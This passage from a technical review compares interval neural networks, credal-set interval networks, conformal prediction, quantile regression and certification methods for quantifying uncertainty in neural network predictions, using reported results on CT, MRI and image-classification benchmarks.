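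Other researchers avoid passing intervals through the whole network. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals to limit how much a network changes when it learns a new task, and applies them to one linear layer at a time, where the bounds are exact. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (Singh, Padmanabha and colleagues, 2026) trains separate networks for the lower and upper bounds on the stress in a material. Both networks start with the weights of a network trained to predict the mean, and training then adjusts them until their bounds enclose the noisy measurements. Both are ordinary networks, so interval arithmetic can't widen the bounds, however deep the networks are.

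## Do interval networks flag errors better than the Gaussian methods?

In their first tests, interval networks located altered or unfamiliar regions of an image better than Monte Carlo dropout, and usually better than a mean-variance network. They were no better than dropout at predicting ordinary errors. Later classification tests compared them with a larger number of Gaussian methods, and the results were less favourable.

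### Three reconstruction tasks

The first tests come from one research group and involve recovering a clean signal or image from a degraded one.

For the deblurring task, Oala and colleagues generated 2,000 one-dimensional signals, each 512 values long and constant between random jumps. They blurred the signals by suppressing rapid variations, trained a network on 1,600 of them to reverse the blur, and tested it on 200. For the denoising task, Macdonald and colleagues added Gaussian noise to greyscale photographs and tested on 68 images.

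The third task is limited-angle CT. A CT scanner combines X-ray views from many directions, but in some dental and breast imaging it can't capture all of them. The researchers simulated scans with a 30° wedge of directions missing, which leaves streaks and missing edges in a standard reconstruction. They then trained a network to repair these defects. The 2,580 images came from ten patients, with eight patients (2,036 images) used for training, one (214) for validation and one (330) for testing.

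Each method assigns an uncertainty to every pixel. The interval network uses the width of its output interval, dropout uses the spread of outputs across repeated runs, and the mean-variance network (ProbOut in the papers) uses the spread it predicts.

### Locating altered regions

Two of the tests alter the input and check whether the uncertainty changes in the same place.

In the first, an optimiser searches for a barely visible change to the input that makes the network produce a chosen fault in a random 50 × 50 square. The fault is leftover noise in the photographs and a darkened patch in the CT scans. The score is the correlation across pixels between the change in uncertainty and the change in the reconstruction.

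The second test adds something absent from the training data. The researchers inserted the outline of a dove into the CT scans, and in half of each photograph they replaced the Gaussian noise with random black and white pixels. The score is the correlation between the change in uncertainty and a map of the altered region.

The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

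| Test | Interval network | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-variance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, adversarial artifact | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.12 |
| CT, unfamiliar object | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Denoising, adversarial artifact | 0.77 ± 0.008 | 0.20 ± 0.001 | 0.81 ± 0.002 |
| Denoising, unfamiliar noise | 0.69 ± 0.006 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |

The interval network clearly performed best on unfamiliar objects and noise. For adversarial artifacts, the mean-variance network was slightly but consistently better in denoising, and on CT it trailed by 0.08, less than its own spread between runs.

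A hospital could not compute these scores, because they subtract the uncertainty for a clean image from the uncertainty for the altered one, and a deployed system has no clean copy, as Oala and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also use the absolute size of the change, so a method that became more confident about the dove would score as well as one that became equally less confident. Three training runs show how much the results depend on the random start, but all 330 CT test images come from one patient, so the results could differ for another patient by an unknown amount.

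### Predicting ordinary errors

The remaining CT test uses unaltered scans. For each image, Oala and colleagues calculate the correlation between the uncertainty and the absolute error, then divide it by the image's mean squared error. The division is meant to stop a poor network from scoring well by being uncertain everywhere.

| Method | Score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 2,211 ± 403 | 0.00074 |
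| Monte Carlo dropout | 2,170 ± 513 | 0.00074 |
| Mean-variance network | 190 ± 28 | 0.0067 |

The average scores of the interval network and dropout differ by 41, about a tenth of the spread of either score. The averages give no evidence that either method is better, but they could hide a small consistent advantage, because both methods used the same trained networks and so share part of that spread.

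The mean-variance network scored only 190, but its squared error was nine times the interval network's. With the same correlation as the interval network, it would have scored about 2,211/9 ≈ 245. Most of the gap could therefore reflect poor reconstructions rather than poor uncertainty estimates. Training on the likelihood can make the predicted mean less accurate. Fitting a variance head to the frozen network, as Jordahn and colleagues later proposed, would have avoided this problem.

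The correlations can't be recovered from the table. Multiplying the average score of 2,211 by the average squared error of 0.00074 gives 1.64, and no correlation exceeds 1. The product is too high because images with the smallest errors count most in the average score. Suppose two scans both have a correlation of 0.6, with squared errors of 0.0002 and 0.00128. Their scores are 3,000 and 469, which average 1,734. If the correlation on the worse scan dropped to zero, the average would fall only to 1,500, but the same drop on the better scan would lower it to 234. The score is therefore least sensitive to how well the uncertainty flags errors in badly reconstructed scans, where a warning matters most.

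### Discrepancies between the papers

The published accounts of these experiments disagree on several details:

- **Training runs:** The 2020 paper by Oala and colleagues reports four runs for the error-detection test, and the 2021 version reports three. The averages and spreads are identical.
- **Dropout passes:** Macdonald and colleagues list 16 passes per CT image, and the 2021 paper lists 128. The correlations are again identical.
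- **Units:** Macdonald and colleagues define the dropout and mean-variance scores as variances, while the 2021 paper defines them as standard deviations. Squaring a set of numbers normally changes its correlation with anything else, so one description is probably wrong.
- **Starting point:** In both 2020 papers, the mean-variance network for CT started from the finished reconstruction network and trained for a further 400 passes through the data. The 2021 paper describes its training as the same as the original network's.

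The number of dropout passes affects how fair the comparison is, because estimating variance from a limited number of passes adds random error that the interval network doesn't have. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the variance estimated at each pixel is typically off by about 37% with 16 passes and 13% with 128. The alteration tests subtract one noisy map from another, which lowers dropout's correlation further.

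The mean-variance network's loss, as printed in two of the papers, contains the absolute value of the log variance. For errors below 1, minimizing this loss would set every variance to 1 and make the uncertainty map uniform. A uniform map could not have reached a correlation of 0.81, so the absolute value is probably a misprint.

### Noise, coverage and direction

Oala and colleagues also added random noise to the signals in the deblurring task. The uncertainty from the interval and mean-variance networks rose with the noise, but dropout did not capture noise in the targets. Dropout was at a disadvantage because the researchers measured its uncertainty only by the spread of its runs and left out the noise variance that Gal and Ghahramani add.

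The interval network reacted more strongly than the mean-variance network, but its interval width isn't on the same scale as the other network's standard deviation. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the width penalty used in this task, the best interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. The width should therefore rise faster than the standard deviation even if both methods capture the noise perfectly.

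The intervals contained 89% of targets in the deblurring task and 76% on CT, where coverage varied by about 6 percentage points between runs. When an interval contains the target, the error is at most the interval's width. Oala and colleagues did not compare coverage with the Gaussian methods, which they describe as unable to bound it. They could have counted how many targets fell within two predicted standard deviations, as Nix and Weigend did in 1994. Without that figure and the average width of each method's ranges, it is hard to judge whether 76% is good.

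An interval can extend further on one side of the prediction than the other, so it can also indicate the direction of the error. Directional accuracy, the share of targets that lie on the longer side, was between 62% and 75% in the deblurring task. On CT, it rose from 57% to 72% as the researchers restricted the test to more lopsided intervals. A symmetric Gaussian gives no direction, so a user would have to guess and would be right 50% of the time.

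This advantage depends on the shape of the errors. In the bus delay example, the longer side of the best interval is above the mean, but only 37% of delays exceed the mean, so directional accuracy would be worse than chance. The good results on these two tasks suggest that the original network's predictions were systematically too high or too low at the pixels with lopsided intervals.

### Missing competitors

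None of these tests included a deep ensemble or a Laplace approximation. Ensembles had performed best in the large 2019 benchmark, and the Laplace approximation shares the interval network's main convenience of working on an already trained network. Oala and colleagues mention conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data. They object that its assumption about the data rarely holds in practice, but their own coverage guarantee depends on a similar assumption.

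The dropout results also depend on the dropout rate. Dropout switched off 70% of the units in the CT network's dropout layers, but only 5% in the denoising network's. Tuning the rate for uncertainty might have improved the results in either case.

### From intervals to credal sets

Interval networks need a different output for classification. Training labels give the correct class a probability of 1 and all others 0, and training intervals to contain these values can make the intervals collapse to single values. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) presents credal-set interval neural networks, which produce a lower and an upper probability for each class.

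A credal set is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. For example, a credal set might allow any probability of rain from 30% to 70%, where a single distribution might give 50%. A wide set represents epistemic uncertainty.

A CreINN first uses interval arithmetic to calculate a range of scores for each class, from L to U. An ordinary classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Applying softmax separately to the lower and upper scores can give a lower bound above the upper one. Wang and colleagues therefore let one class vary at a time and hold the others at their midpoints m:

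lower probability of class k = exp(L_k) / (exp(L_k) + Σ exp(m_j))

upper probability of class k = exp(U_k) / (exp(U_k) + Σ exp(m_j))

The sums run over the other classes. For example, suppose three classes have scores in [0, 1], [−1, 0] and [1, 3]. The formulas give probabilities in [0.111, 0.254], [0.039, 0.100] and [0.547, 0.899]. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the third class's probability must lie between 1 − 0.254 − 0.100 ≈ 0.647 and 1 − 0.111 − 0.039 = 0.850. The credal set contains every distribution that satisfies these limits.

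To choose a class, the network picks the point the same fraction of the way up each interval, using the fraction that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example the fraction is one half, which gives 0.182, 0.069 and 0.748. The highest entropy in the set, 1.24 bits, measures total uncertainty. The lowest, 0.73 bits, measures the aleatoric part, and the difference of 0.51 bits is the epistemic part.

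The probability limits are not strict bounds. If the three scores can vary independently, the first class can have any probability from 0.045 to 0.468, not just those in [0.111, 0.254]. Wang and colleagues say the narrower range contains the prediction of every network inside the weight intervals, but their argument assumes the other scores stay at their midpoints.

Training also does little to control the interval widths. The loss uses only the single distribution chosen for classification, so it has no term for coverage or width, and the coverage argument of Oala and colleagues does not apply here. Wang and colleagues point out that the weight intervals had non-zero widths after training. But the intervals were initialized with random non-zero widths, so some of the final width may be left over from initialization.

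The method rescales the intervals' half-widths at each layer to stop them from growing through a 50-layer network. It subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation, applies a learned scale and shift, and takes the absolute value. With a scale of 1 and no shift, half-widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the narrowest interval ends up as wide as the widest. The learned shift can prevent this, but the loss doesn't require it to.

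### CreINNs against variational networks and ensembles

Wang and colleagues trained each model 15 times on the CIFAR-10 photographs and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. They compared interval networks with methods that included the Laplace bridge, which converts a Gaussian over class scores into a distribution over class probabilities, and variational networks trained with Flipout. The last two columns give the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 50% is chance.

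| Method | Accuracy | Detection, epistemic uncertainty | Detection, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreINN | 84.2% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Variational (Flipout) | 74.4% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Laplace bridge | 85.7% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Ten ordinary networks | 85.2% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| Five CreINNs | 87.3% | 79.1% | 89.5% |
| Five variational networks | 78.8% | 68.0% | 75.8% |
| Five Laplace-bridge networks | 89.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

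A single CreINN was much more accurate than the variational network, but its advantage in detection was within the variation between runs. Five CreINNs were clearly better than ten ordinary networks, which have about as many parameters in total, when detection used total uncertainty. They were about equal when it used epistemic uncertainty, which credal sets are supposed to improve. The Laplace bridge beat CreINNs in most comparisons. The highest detection rate using epistemic uncertainty, 84.5%, came from five networks trained with a variational method that works on functions instead of weights.

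Another test rejects the most uncertain predictions first and averages the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. A single CreINN scored 0.943 using total uncertainty. An ordinary network scored 0.950, even though its accuracy before any rejections was lower (81.4%). On familiar images, then, the intervals ranked predictions no better than an ordinary network's own probabilities did.

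In detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, five CreINNs scored 0.960 on the same measure and a deep ensemble scored 0.954. With epistemic uncertainty alone, the CreINNs scored 0.938 and the ensemble 0.948. The comparison excluded the variational networks because they fitted the X-rays too poorly.

A CreINN took 4.56 times as long per prediction as an ordinary network, while the Flipout network took 133 times as long with ten samples. Each Flipout sample therefore took over 13 times as long as an ordinary prediction, so much of the difference probably comes from slow software. The Laplace bridge took 1.38 times as long as an ordinary network.

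CreINNs can also process inputs given as ranges, such as a photograph whose brightness is known only approximately. The networks' uncertainty estimates rose as Wang and colleagues made the test images noisier or brighter. The Gaussian baselines could not process such inputs, so this test could not compare them with CreINNs.

### Newer and less favourable results

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) tested CreINNs again in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the method, so they had no reason to make it look bad.

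| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.3% | 0.067 | 65.5% | 0.236 |
| CreINN | 88.4% | 0.011 | 44.3% | 0.183 |
| Laplace bridge | 89.2% | 0.057 | 71.3% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.8% | 0.008 | 74.1% | 0.038 |

On CIFAR-10, the CreINN was far better calibrated than the Laplace bridge and nearly as well calibrated as the ensemble. But it was less accurate than the ordinary network, whereas in the earlier study it was more accurate. The ordinary network in that study reached only 81.4% accuracy, so part of the CreINN's advantage there may have come from a weak baseline. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the CreINN's accuracy was 21 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

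Manchingal and colleagues also use a score that combines the distance from the correct answer to the nearest point of the credal set with a penalty for the set's size. On CIFAR-10, the CreINN came second of six methods, behind the ensemble, when the penalty was small, and fourth when it was largest. But the combined score can be misleading. On CIFAR-100 it ranked the CreINN above the ensemble (2.77 against 3.20, where lower is better) because the ensemble's set of predictions was larger. Averaging those predictions in the usual way reduced the ensemble's score to 1.06. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) finds that the size penalty has little connection with a model's confidence.

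Sultana, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared a variational network with an interval network on two small image datasets. With eight hidden units, the interval network classified 91.1% of handwritten digits correctly and the variational network 72.4%. On clothing pictures, the figures were 82.4% and 58.9%. But the interval network trained on digits gave unfamiliar clothing pictures higher uncertainty than digits only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Starting its training from weights derived from the variational network's Gaussians raised this to 67%.

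The 53% is weak evidence against interval widths because this network averages the two ends of each interval and gets its uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout instead of the widths. Sultana and colleagues give no detection result for the variational network, so the experiment compares the interval network with a Gaussian method on accuracy but not on uncertainty.

Much recent work on credal sets builds them from several ordinary networks instead of from interval weights. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) compares its method with four others it calls state of the art, and CreINNs are not among them. One of the four, credal deep ensembles, trains networks with ordinary weights to output probability intervals. Gillis and Trappenberg say this method detects unfamiliar inputs better than standard ensembles while using the same amount of compute, but note that researchers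 have tested it in few fields.

Credal sets don't guarantee good detection either. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), detection scores on medical images ranged from 0 to 0.79 for a credal version of a Bayesian network and from 0.04 to 0.78 for a credal ensemble. On the usual scale, 0.5 is chance, so in the worst cases these methods were more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

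## What do other kinds of bounds guarantee, and at what price?

The coverage guarantee for interval networks applies only to widened intervals, and only if training has reached its optimum. Several other methods offer firmer guarantees. Some are statistical and limit how often true values fall outside the bounds, provided the data meet some condition. Others are mathematical and limit what the network can output, whatever the true values are.

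Suppose a broken network outputs 10 for every input. The tightest mathematical bounds on its output are both 10, which is correct but gives no information about the true values. A statistical bound for the same network would have to be wide enough to contain most of the true values, so its width would show that the network is inaccurate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of each range from the network's errors on held-out data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe several versions, of which split conformal prediction is the most common in practice. For a network that predicts a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), it has four steps:

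1. Train the network on one part of the data.
2. For each of n held-out examples, divide the size of the error by the predicted standard deviation to get a score, s = |y − μ(x)| / σ(x).
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and 1 − α is the target coverage.
4. For a new input, return the range μ(x) ± qσ(x).

With 99 held-out examples and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 2.3, the range is the predicted mean plus or minus 2.3 predicted standard deviations. A correct Gaussian would need only 1.645, so either the predicted standard deviations were too small or the errors weren't Gaussian. Conformal prediction corrects the coverage but doesn't identify the cause.

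This adjusts the Gaussian rather than replacing it, because the network still determines the centre of each range and the relative widths. The overall scale of the predicted deviations no longer matters, since halving all of them would double every score, and therefore q, leaving the ranges unchanged.

Using the plain error |y − μ(x)| as the score gives every input a range of the same width. In an example from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), ranges of nearly constant width covered too many values at small inputs and too few at large ones. Dividing the errors by an estimate of their spread kept coverage near 90% throughout. For classification, the score can be minus the predicted probability of the correct class, which produces a set of plausible classes, unlike a credal set, which contains probability distributions.

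### The rank argument

The proof of coverage uses only the order of the scores. If the 99 held-out examples and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order, and no scores are tied, then the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true value lies inside the range exactly when this score is at most q, the 90th smallest held-out score. This happens exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the coverage is 90%. Ties can raise the coverage but cannot lower it.

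In general, the coverage is at least k/(n + 1), which is never below the target. This guarantee does not depend on the shape of the errors or the quality of the network, but a bad network's ranges are very wide.

The method needs enough held-out data to give a finite range. With eight examples and a 90% target, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only valid range is infinite. A 90% target requires at least nine examples, a 95% target 19 and a 99.9% target 999. Gaussian overbounds deal with much rarer errors, and they need less data than this method would because they assume a shape for the tail.

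The 90% is also an average over all the held-out sets that might have been drawn. If the examples are independent, coverage varies from one set of 99 to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points.

Holding data back for calibration leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every example for both, but it requires retraining the network for each candidate answer to a new input, which is rarely practical for deep networks.

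### Exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged, so that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

Real data often violate this assumption. For example, a sensor drifts as it ages, or a hospital buys a new scanner. The new errors may then tend to be larger than the held-out ones, so the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

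Oala and colleagues raise this objection to conformal prediction, but their interval networks need a similar assumption about the data. The interval networks also need training to succeed, while conformal prediction assumes nothing about the training.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) offers a partial remedy for data that change over time. It gives each held-out example a weight, such as a higher one for recent examples, and computes q from the weighted scores. The coverage is then at least

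1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ

where the wᵢ are the weights, scaled to add up to at most one. The distance dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the errors would change if the new example swapped places with example i. It is zero for exchangeable data. Suppose dᵢ is 0.01 for the recent half of the examples and 0.2 for the older half. Equal weights could then lose about 10.5 percentage points of coverage, while using only the recent half could lose about one. But the distances are unknown in practice, so a user can't calculate the remaining guarantee, and ignoring old examples makes q less stable.

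The weights are easier to choose if the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same. Each input's weight is then how common it is in the new data divided by how common it was in the held-out data. If night-time photographs made up half of the held-out set but make up 90% of the new data, they get a weight of 1.8 and daytime photographs get 0.2. This restores the coverage guarantee if the ratios are right.

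### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over inputs, so it may cover easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely. Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each input, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can usefully guarantee this for continuous inputs without assumptions about the data.

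The proof starts with a method that learns from 1,000 examples, any input x, and any value y, however absurd. Imagine a second world identical to ours except that one example in a million is exactly the pair (x, y). A continuous input otherwise never takes the exact value x, so the answer at x in the second world is always y. A method with the guarantee must therefore include y in its range for x there at least 90% of the time.

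However, 99.9% of the time, 1,000 examples from the second world contain no such pair and are indistinguishable from examples from our world. So the range for x must also include y at least 89.9% of the time in our world. Making the pair rarer and rarer raises this minimum to 90%. Because y could be any value, the range must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

A method would do just as well if it ignored the data and returned the entire number line 90% of the time and an empty range otherwise. The result holds for every continuous distribution of inputs, including the simplest, so no method can offer this guarantee everywhere and still give short ranges on easy problems. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. A Gaussian avoids the problem only by assumption. Its ranges have the correct coverage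 at every input if the errors are Gaussian and the network has learned the right mean and variance.

Dividing errors by their predicted standard deviation helps, but *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) points out that this fails when the error distributions for different inputs have the same spread but different shapes. Suppose half the inputs always have errors of +1 or −1. The other half have an error of 0 in 80% of cases and +2.24 or −2.24 in the rest. The errors in both halves have a standard deviation of 1, so every range gets the same width. Ranges of one standard deviation either way cover 90% of values overall, but 100% in the first half and only 80% in the second.

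A user can get an intermediate guarantee by dividing the inputs into groups beforehand, such as scans from different hospitals, and computing a separate q for each group. Each group then has 90% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that a single q gives ranges that are too narrow for any group with unusually large errors. Using separate values of q requires more data, since every group needs its own held-out examples.

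Another approach uses neighbours instead of fixed groups. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) describes methods in which q varies with the input. The version in *Deep Kernel Survival Analysis and Subject-Specific Survival Time Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives more weight to held-out errors from similar inputs and treats the new example's error as infinite. If an input has so few neighbours that this infinite error gets more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% range becomes infinite. The coverage applies to inputs drawn from around the new one, not to that exact input. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) surveys several such compromises and adds another.

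### Quantile regression

A range of the form μ(x) ± qσ(x) is always symmetric. Quantile regression instead trains a network to output the ends of the range directly. To learn the value that a share τ of the answers fall below, it uses the pinball loss for a prediction u:

τ(y − u) if y is above u

(1 − τ)(u − y) if y is below u

A small increase in u lowers the loss at rate τ for every answer above u and raises it at rate 1 − τ for every answer below u. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the answers lie below u. For τ = 0.95, the loss for predicting too low is 19 times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount.

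Two outputs, for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, form a 90% range that assumes no particular shape. Because the network only estimates these quantiles, the actual coverage may differ. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) corrects it with the score

max(L(x) − y, y − U(x))

where L(x) and U(x) are the predicted ends. The score is positive outside the range and negative inside it. The method finds q as before and moves both ends outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative.

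The bus delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so their true quantiles are 0.5 and 30 minutes. A network that learned 1.5 and 27 instead would cover 79% of delays. With plenty of held-out data, the correction would widen this range by about 1.1 minutes at each end, to between 0.4 and 28.1 minutes. About 4% of delays fall below the new range and 6% above it, so the correction controls the total share of misses but not how they are split between the two sides. The same correction would guarantee marginal coverage for an interval network's bounds.

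### Two tests on medical images

Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, applied this approach to MRI scans shortened by taking fewer measurements. They froze a network that reconstructs the image and trained two more to predict a lower and an upper quantile for each pixel. They then multiplied the distances from the reconstruction to both quantiles by a single factor, chosen on held-out scans.

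For brain scans, the factor rose from 1.31 at twice the normal speed to 1.87 at ten times, so the learned ranges were too narrow, and more so on harder problems. At four times the normal speed, the width of the ranges had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual error, compared with 0.69 for a network trained to predict the size of the error. On knee scans, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.24.

These correlations support quantile regression but not the conformal correction, because multiplying every width by the same factor leaves them unchanged. Giannakopoulos and colleagues also blurred the width and error maps before comparing them, which hides disagreements between them at individual pixels. They don't report how many pixels the ranges covered on the test scans, which is what the correction is meant to guarantee.

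They added a safety margin because they had a limited number of held-out scans. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard formula for such a margin, gives √(ln 10 / (2n)) for n independent scans at 90% confidence. That is 4.1 percentage points for their 689 brain scans and 15.2 for their 50 knee scans. If the target was 90% coverage, the knee margin alone would exceed the 10% of misses allowed. Counting each slice of a scan as a separate image would shrink the margin, but slices of the same knee aren't independent, as the formula requires.

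Pixel ranges can also fail for the quantities that doctors use. In *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2025) studied CT scans reconstructed from a few X-ray views. They reconstructed each scan repeatedly from random starts, measured a quantity such as fat mass in every version, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a range. They used held-out scans to correct each end separately. The table shows how often the resulting ranges contained the true value, where the target was 90%.

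| Quantity | Corrected for the quantity | Uncorrected | Corrected for each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat mass | 90.2% | 80.4% | 31.6% |
| Maximum dose to the heart | 93.2% | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Heart volume | 93.5% | 44.1% | 22.5% |
| Right lung volume | 93.0% | 17.6% | 0% |

For fat mass, the pixel-based ranges were 3.12 times as wide as the best ones but contained the true value less than a third of the time. Covering 90% of pixel values doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for quantities that depend on many pixels together, because an image in which every pixel takes its lowest plausible value is not a plausible scan. Users should therefore calibrate ranges for the quantity they will base a decision on.

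The fat-mass result probably slightly overstates how well the ranges would work for new patients. The 795 slices came from 265 patients, and the random splits put 596 slices in the calibration set and 199 in the test set. Since 596 isn't a multiple of three, these splits probably separated slices rather than patients, so the test set included patients whose other slices had helped set the ranges.

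### Interval predictor models

An interval predictor model learns a centre line and a half-width h, making h as small as possible while keeping every training value inside the band. *Efficient Training of Interval Neural Networks for Imprecise Training Data* (Sadeghi, De Angelis and Patelli, 2019) uses a neural network for the centre line and calls the result an interval neural network, although its weights are ordinary numbers.

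The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, which treats each training example as a constraint and bounds how many new examples will fall outside the band. Usually only a few training examples touch the band's edges and determine where they lie. Removing any of the others would leave the band unchanged, so the others act almost like test examples that all fell inside it.

For simple models, whose loss has a single valley, the guarantee depends on the number of adjustable quantities, d. With N independent examples, the probability of ending up with a band that misses more than a share ε of new values is at most

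Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from N. A straight line with a constant half-width has three adjustable quantities: its slope, its height and h. With 100 examples, the probability that it misses more than 10% of new values is at most 0.2%.

The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the guarantee depends on how many examples determine the band. With 1,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, the upper limit on the share of points outside the band is 6.6% if ten examples determine it and 19.8% if 50 do. Counting those examples requires retraining the network many times.

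Sadeghi and colleagues therefore prefer to count misses on test data. In one experiment, one of 250 test values fell outside the band. If the true share of misses were above 3.6%, one miss or none would occur less than 0.1% of the time, so they can say with 99.9% confidence that the share is at most 3.6%. This holds even if the training went badly, as long as the test data are a random sample of the data the network will be used on. The same method would work for the two-standard-deviation ranges of a Gaussian network. Its limit applies to one particular trained network, whereas the standard conformal guarantee is an average over held-out sets.

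If a band must enclose every training value, a single outlier can set its width for all inputs. Sadeghi and colleagues reduce this effect by minimising the largest error in each small batch. Reducing the batch size from 200 to 20 narrowed the half-width from 0.015 to 0.010, but raised the number of misses from one to five and the limit from 3.6% to 6.4%. A band whose width varied with the input was slightly narrower on average than the batch-of-20 band, with a half-width of 0.0097, and had two misses and a limit of 4.4%. Unlike a Gaussian, none of these bands indicates which values inside it are more likely.

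### Certifying a network with Gaussian weights

Statistical guarantees don't cover an attacker who alters an input on purpose, because altered inputs aren't exchangeable with the held-out ones. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, address this with a mathematical guarantee for networks that have a distribution over their weights. The user chooses a region of inputs, such as every version of an X-ray in which no pixel changes by more than ε, and a set of safe outputs. The method then calculates a lower limit on the probability that a network drawn from the Gaussian gives a safe output for every input in the region:

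1. Draw a set of weights and build a box around it that extends a chosen number of standard deviations either side of each weight.
2. Use interval arithmetic to bound the outputs for all the weights in the box and all the inputs in the region.
3. Keep the box if all those outputs are safe.
4. Repeat, then add up the Gaussian probabilities of the boxes that passed, making sure not to count any overlap twice.

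For independent weights, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for the individual weights, so this last step is exact. But the product shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. The table gives the probability of a single box centred on the mean.

| Half-width of the box | 1 weight | 1,000 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 deviations | 99.7% | 6.7% | almost 0 |
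| 4 deviations | 99.994% | 93.9% | almost 0 |
| 5 deviations | 99.99994% | 99.9% | 56% |

Wider boxes solve this problem but loosen the bounds, because interval widths add up faster than standard deviations. If a unit adds up 1,000 equal inputs and its weights all have the same standard deviation, a box of four standard deviations per weight allows the sum to move by about 126 of its own standard deviations. Bounds this wide will rarely be safe. Boxes of one standard deviation give tighter bounds, but each has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so no feasible number of them would have a useful total probability.

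The method can also bound the averaged prediction. Suppose the boxes hold 80% of the probability, and the correct class always gets a predicted probability between 0.90 and 0.95 inside them. Assuming the class gets 0 in the remaining 20% gives a lower limit of 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, and assuming it gets 1 there gives an upper limit of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96.

In practice, useful limits mostly required small networks and special training. A single box was enough to give a lower limit of 0.8 for an aircraft collision-avoidance controller with 125 hidden units that had been trained to resist small changes to its inputs. On handwritten digits, the same kind of training gave useful limits for pixel changes of up to 0.1. With ordinary training, the limits were uneven even for changes of 0.001. They were low in one experiment, while in another they were above 0.7 for networks with one hidden layer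 but poor for deeper ones.

Wicker and colleagues also used bounds to check whether a network stays cautious on unfamiliar images. They trained it to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, gave it pictures of digits and clothing, and tried to guarantee that its confidence would stay below 80% under any small change to the pixels. They could do this for some of the pictures, but not at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. Their bounds on how well the network resisted small changes to real X-rays were still useful at 128 × 128.

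All these certificates apply to the Gaussian that training produced, which may approximate the posterior poorly. Networks trained with Bayes by Backprop had lower certified probabilities than those trained with other variational methods, and Wicker and colleagues suspect this was because their Gaussians were wider. If so, a Gaussian that understates the uncertainty is easier to certify than one that represents it accurately.

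### Random inputs to a fixed network

In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) keep the weights fixed and treat the inputs as random, as when a sensor has known noise. For every value t, they bound the probability that the output is at most t. These bounds cover the whole output distribution, including any skew or separate peaks that a Gaussian would miss.

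The method finds the part of each linear region of a ReLU network where the output is at most t, then adds up the probabilities of those parts. For example, suppose a network outputs |x| and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2. The output is at most 0.5 when x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is a third of the range, so the probability is 1/3. For a network with smooth activation functions, the method builds one ReLU network that is never below it and another that is never above it. Using more linear pieces brings the two bounds as close together as the user wants.

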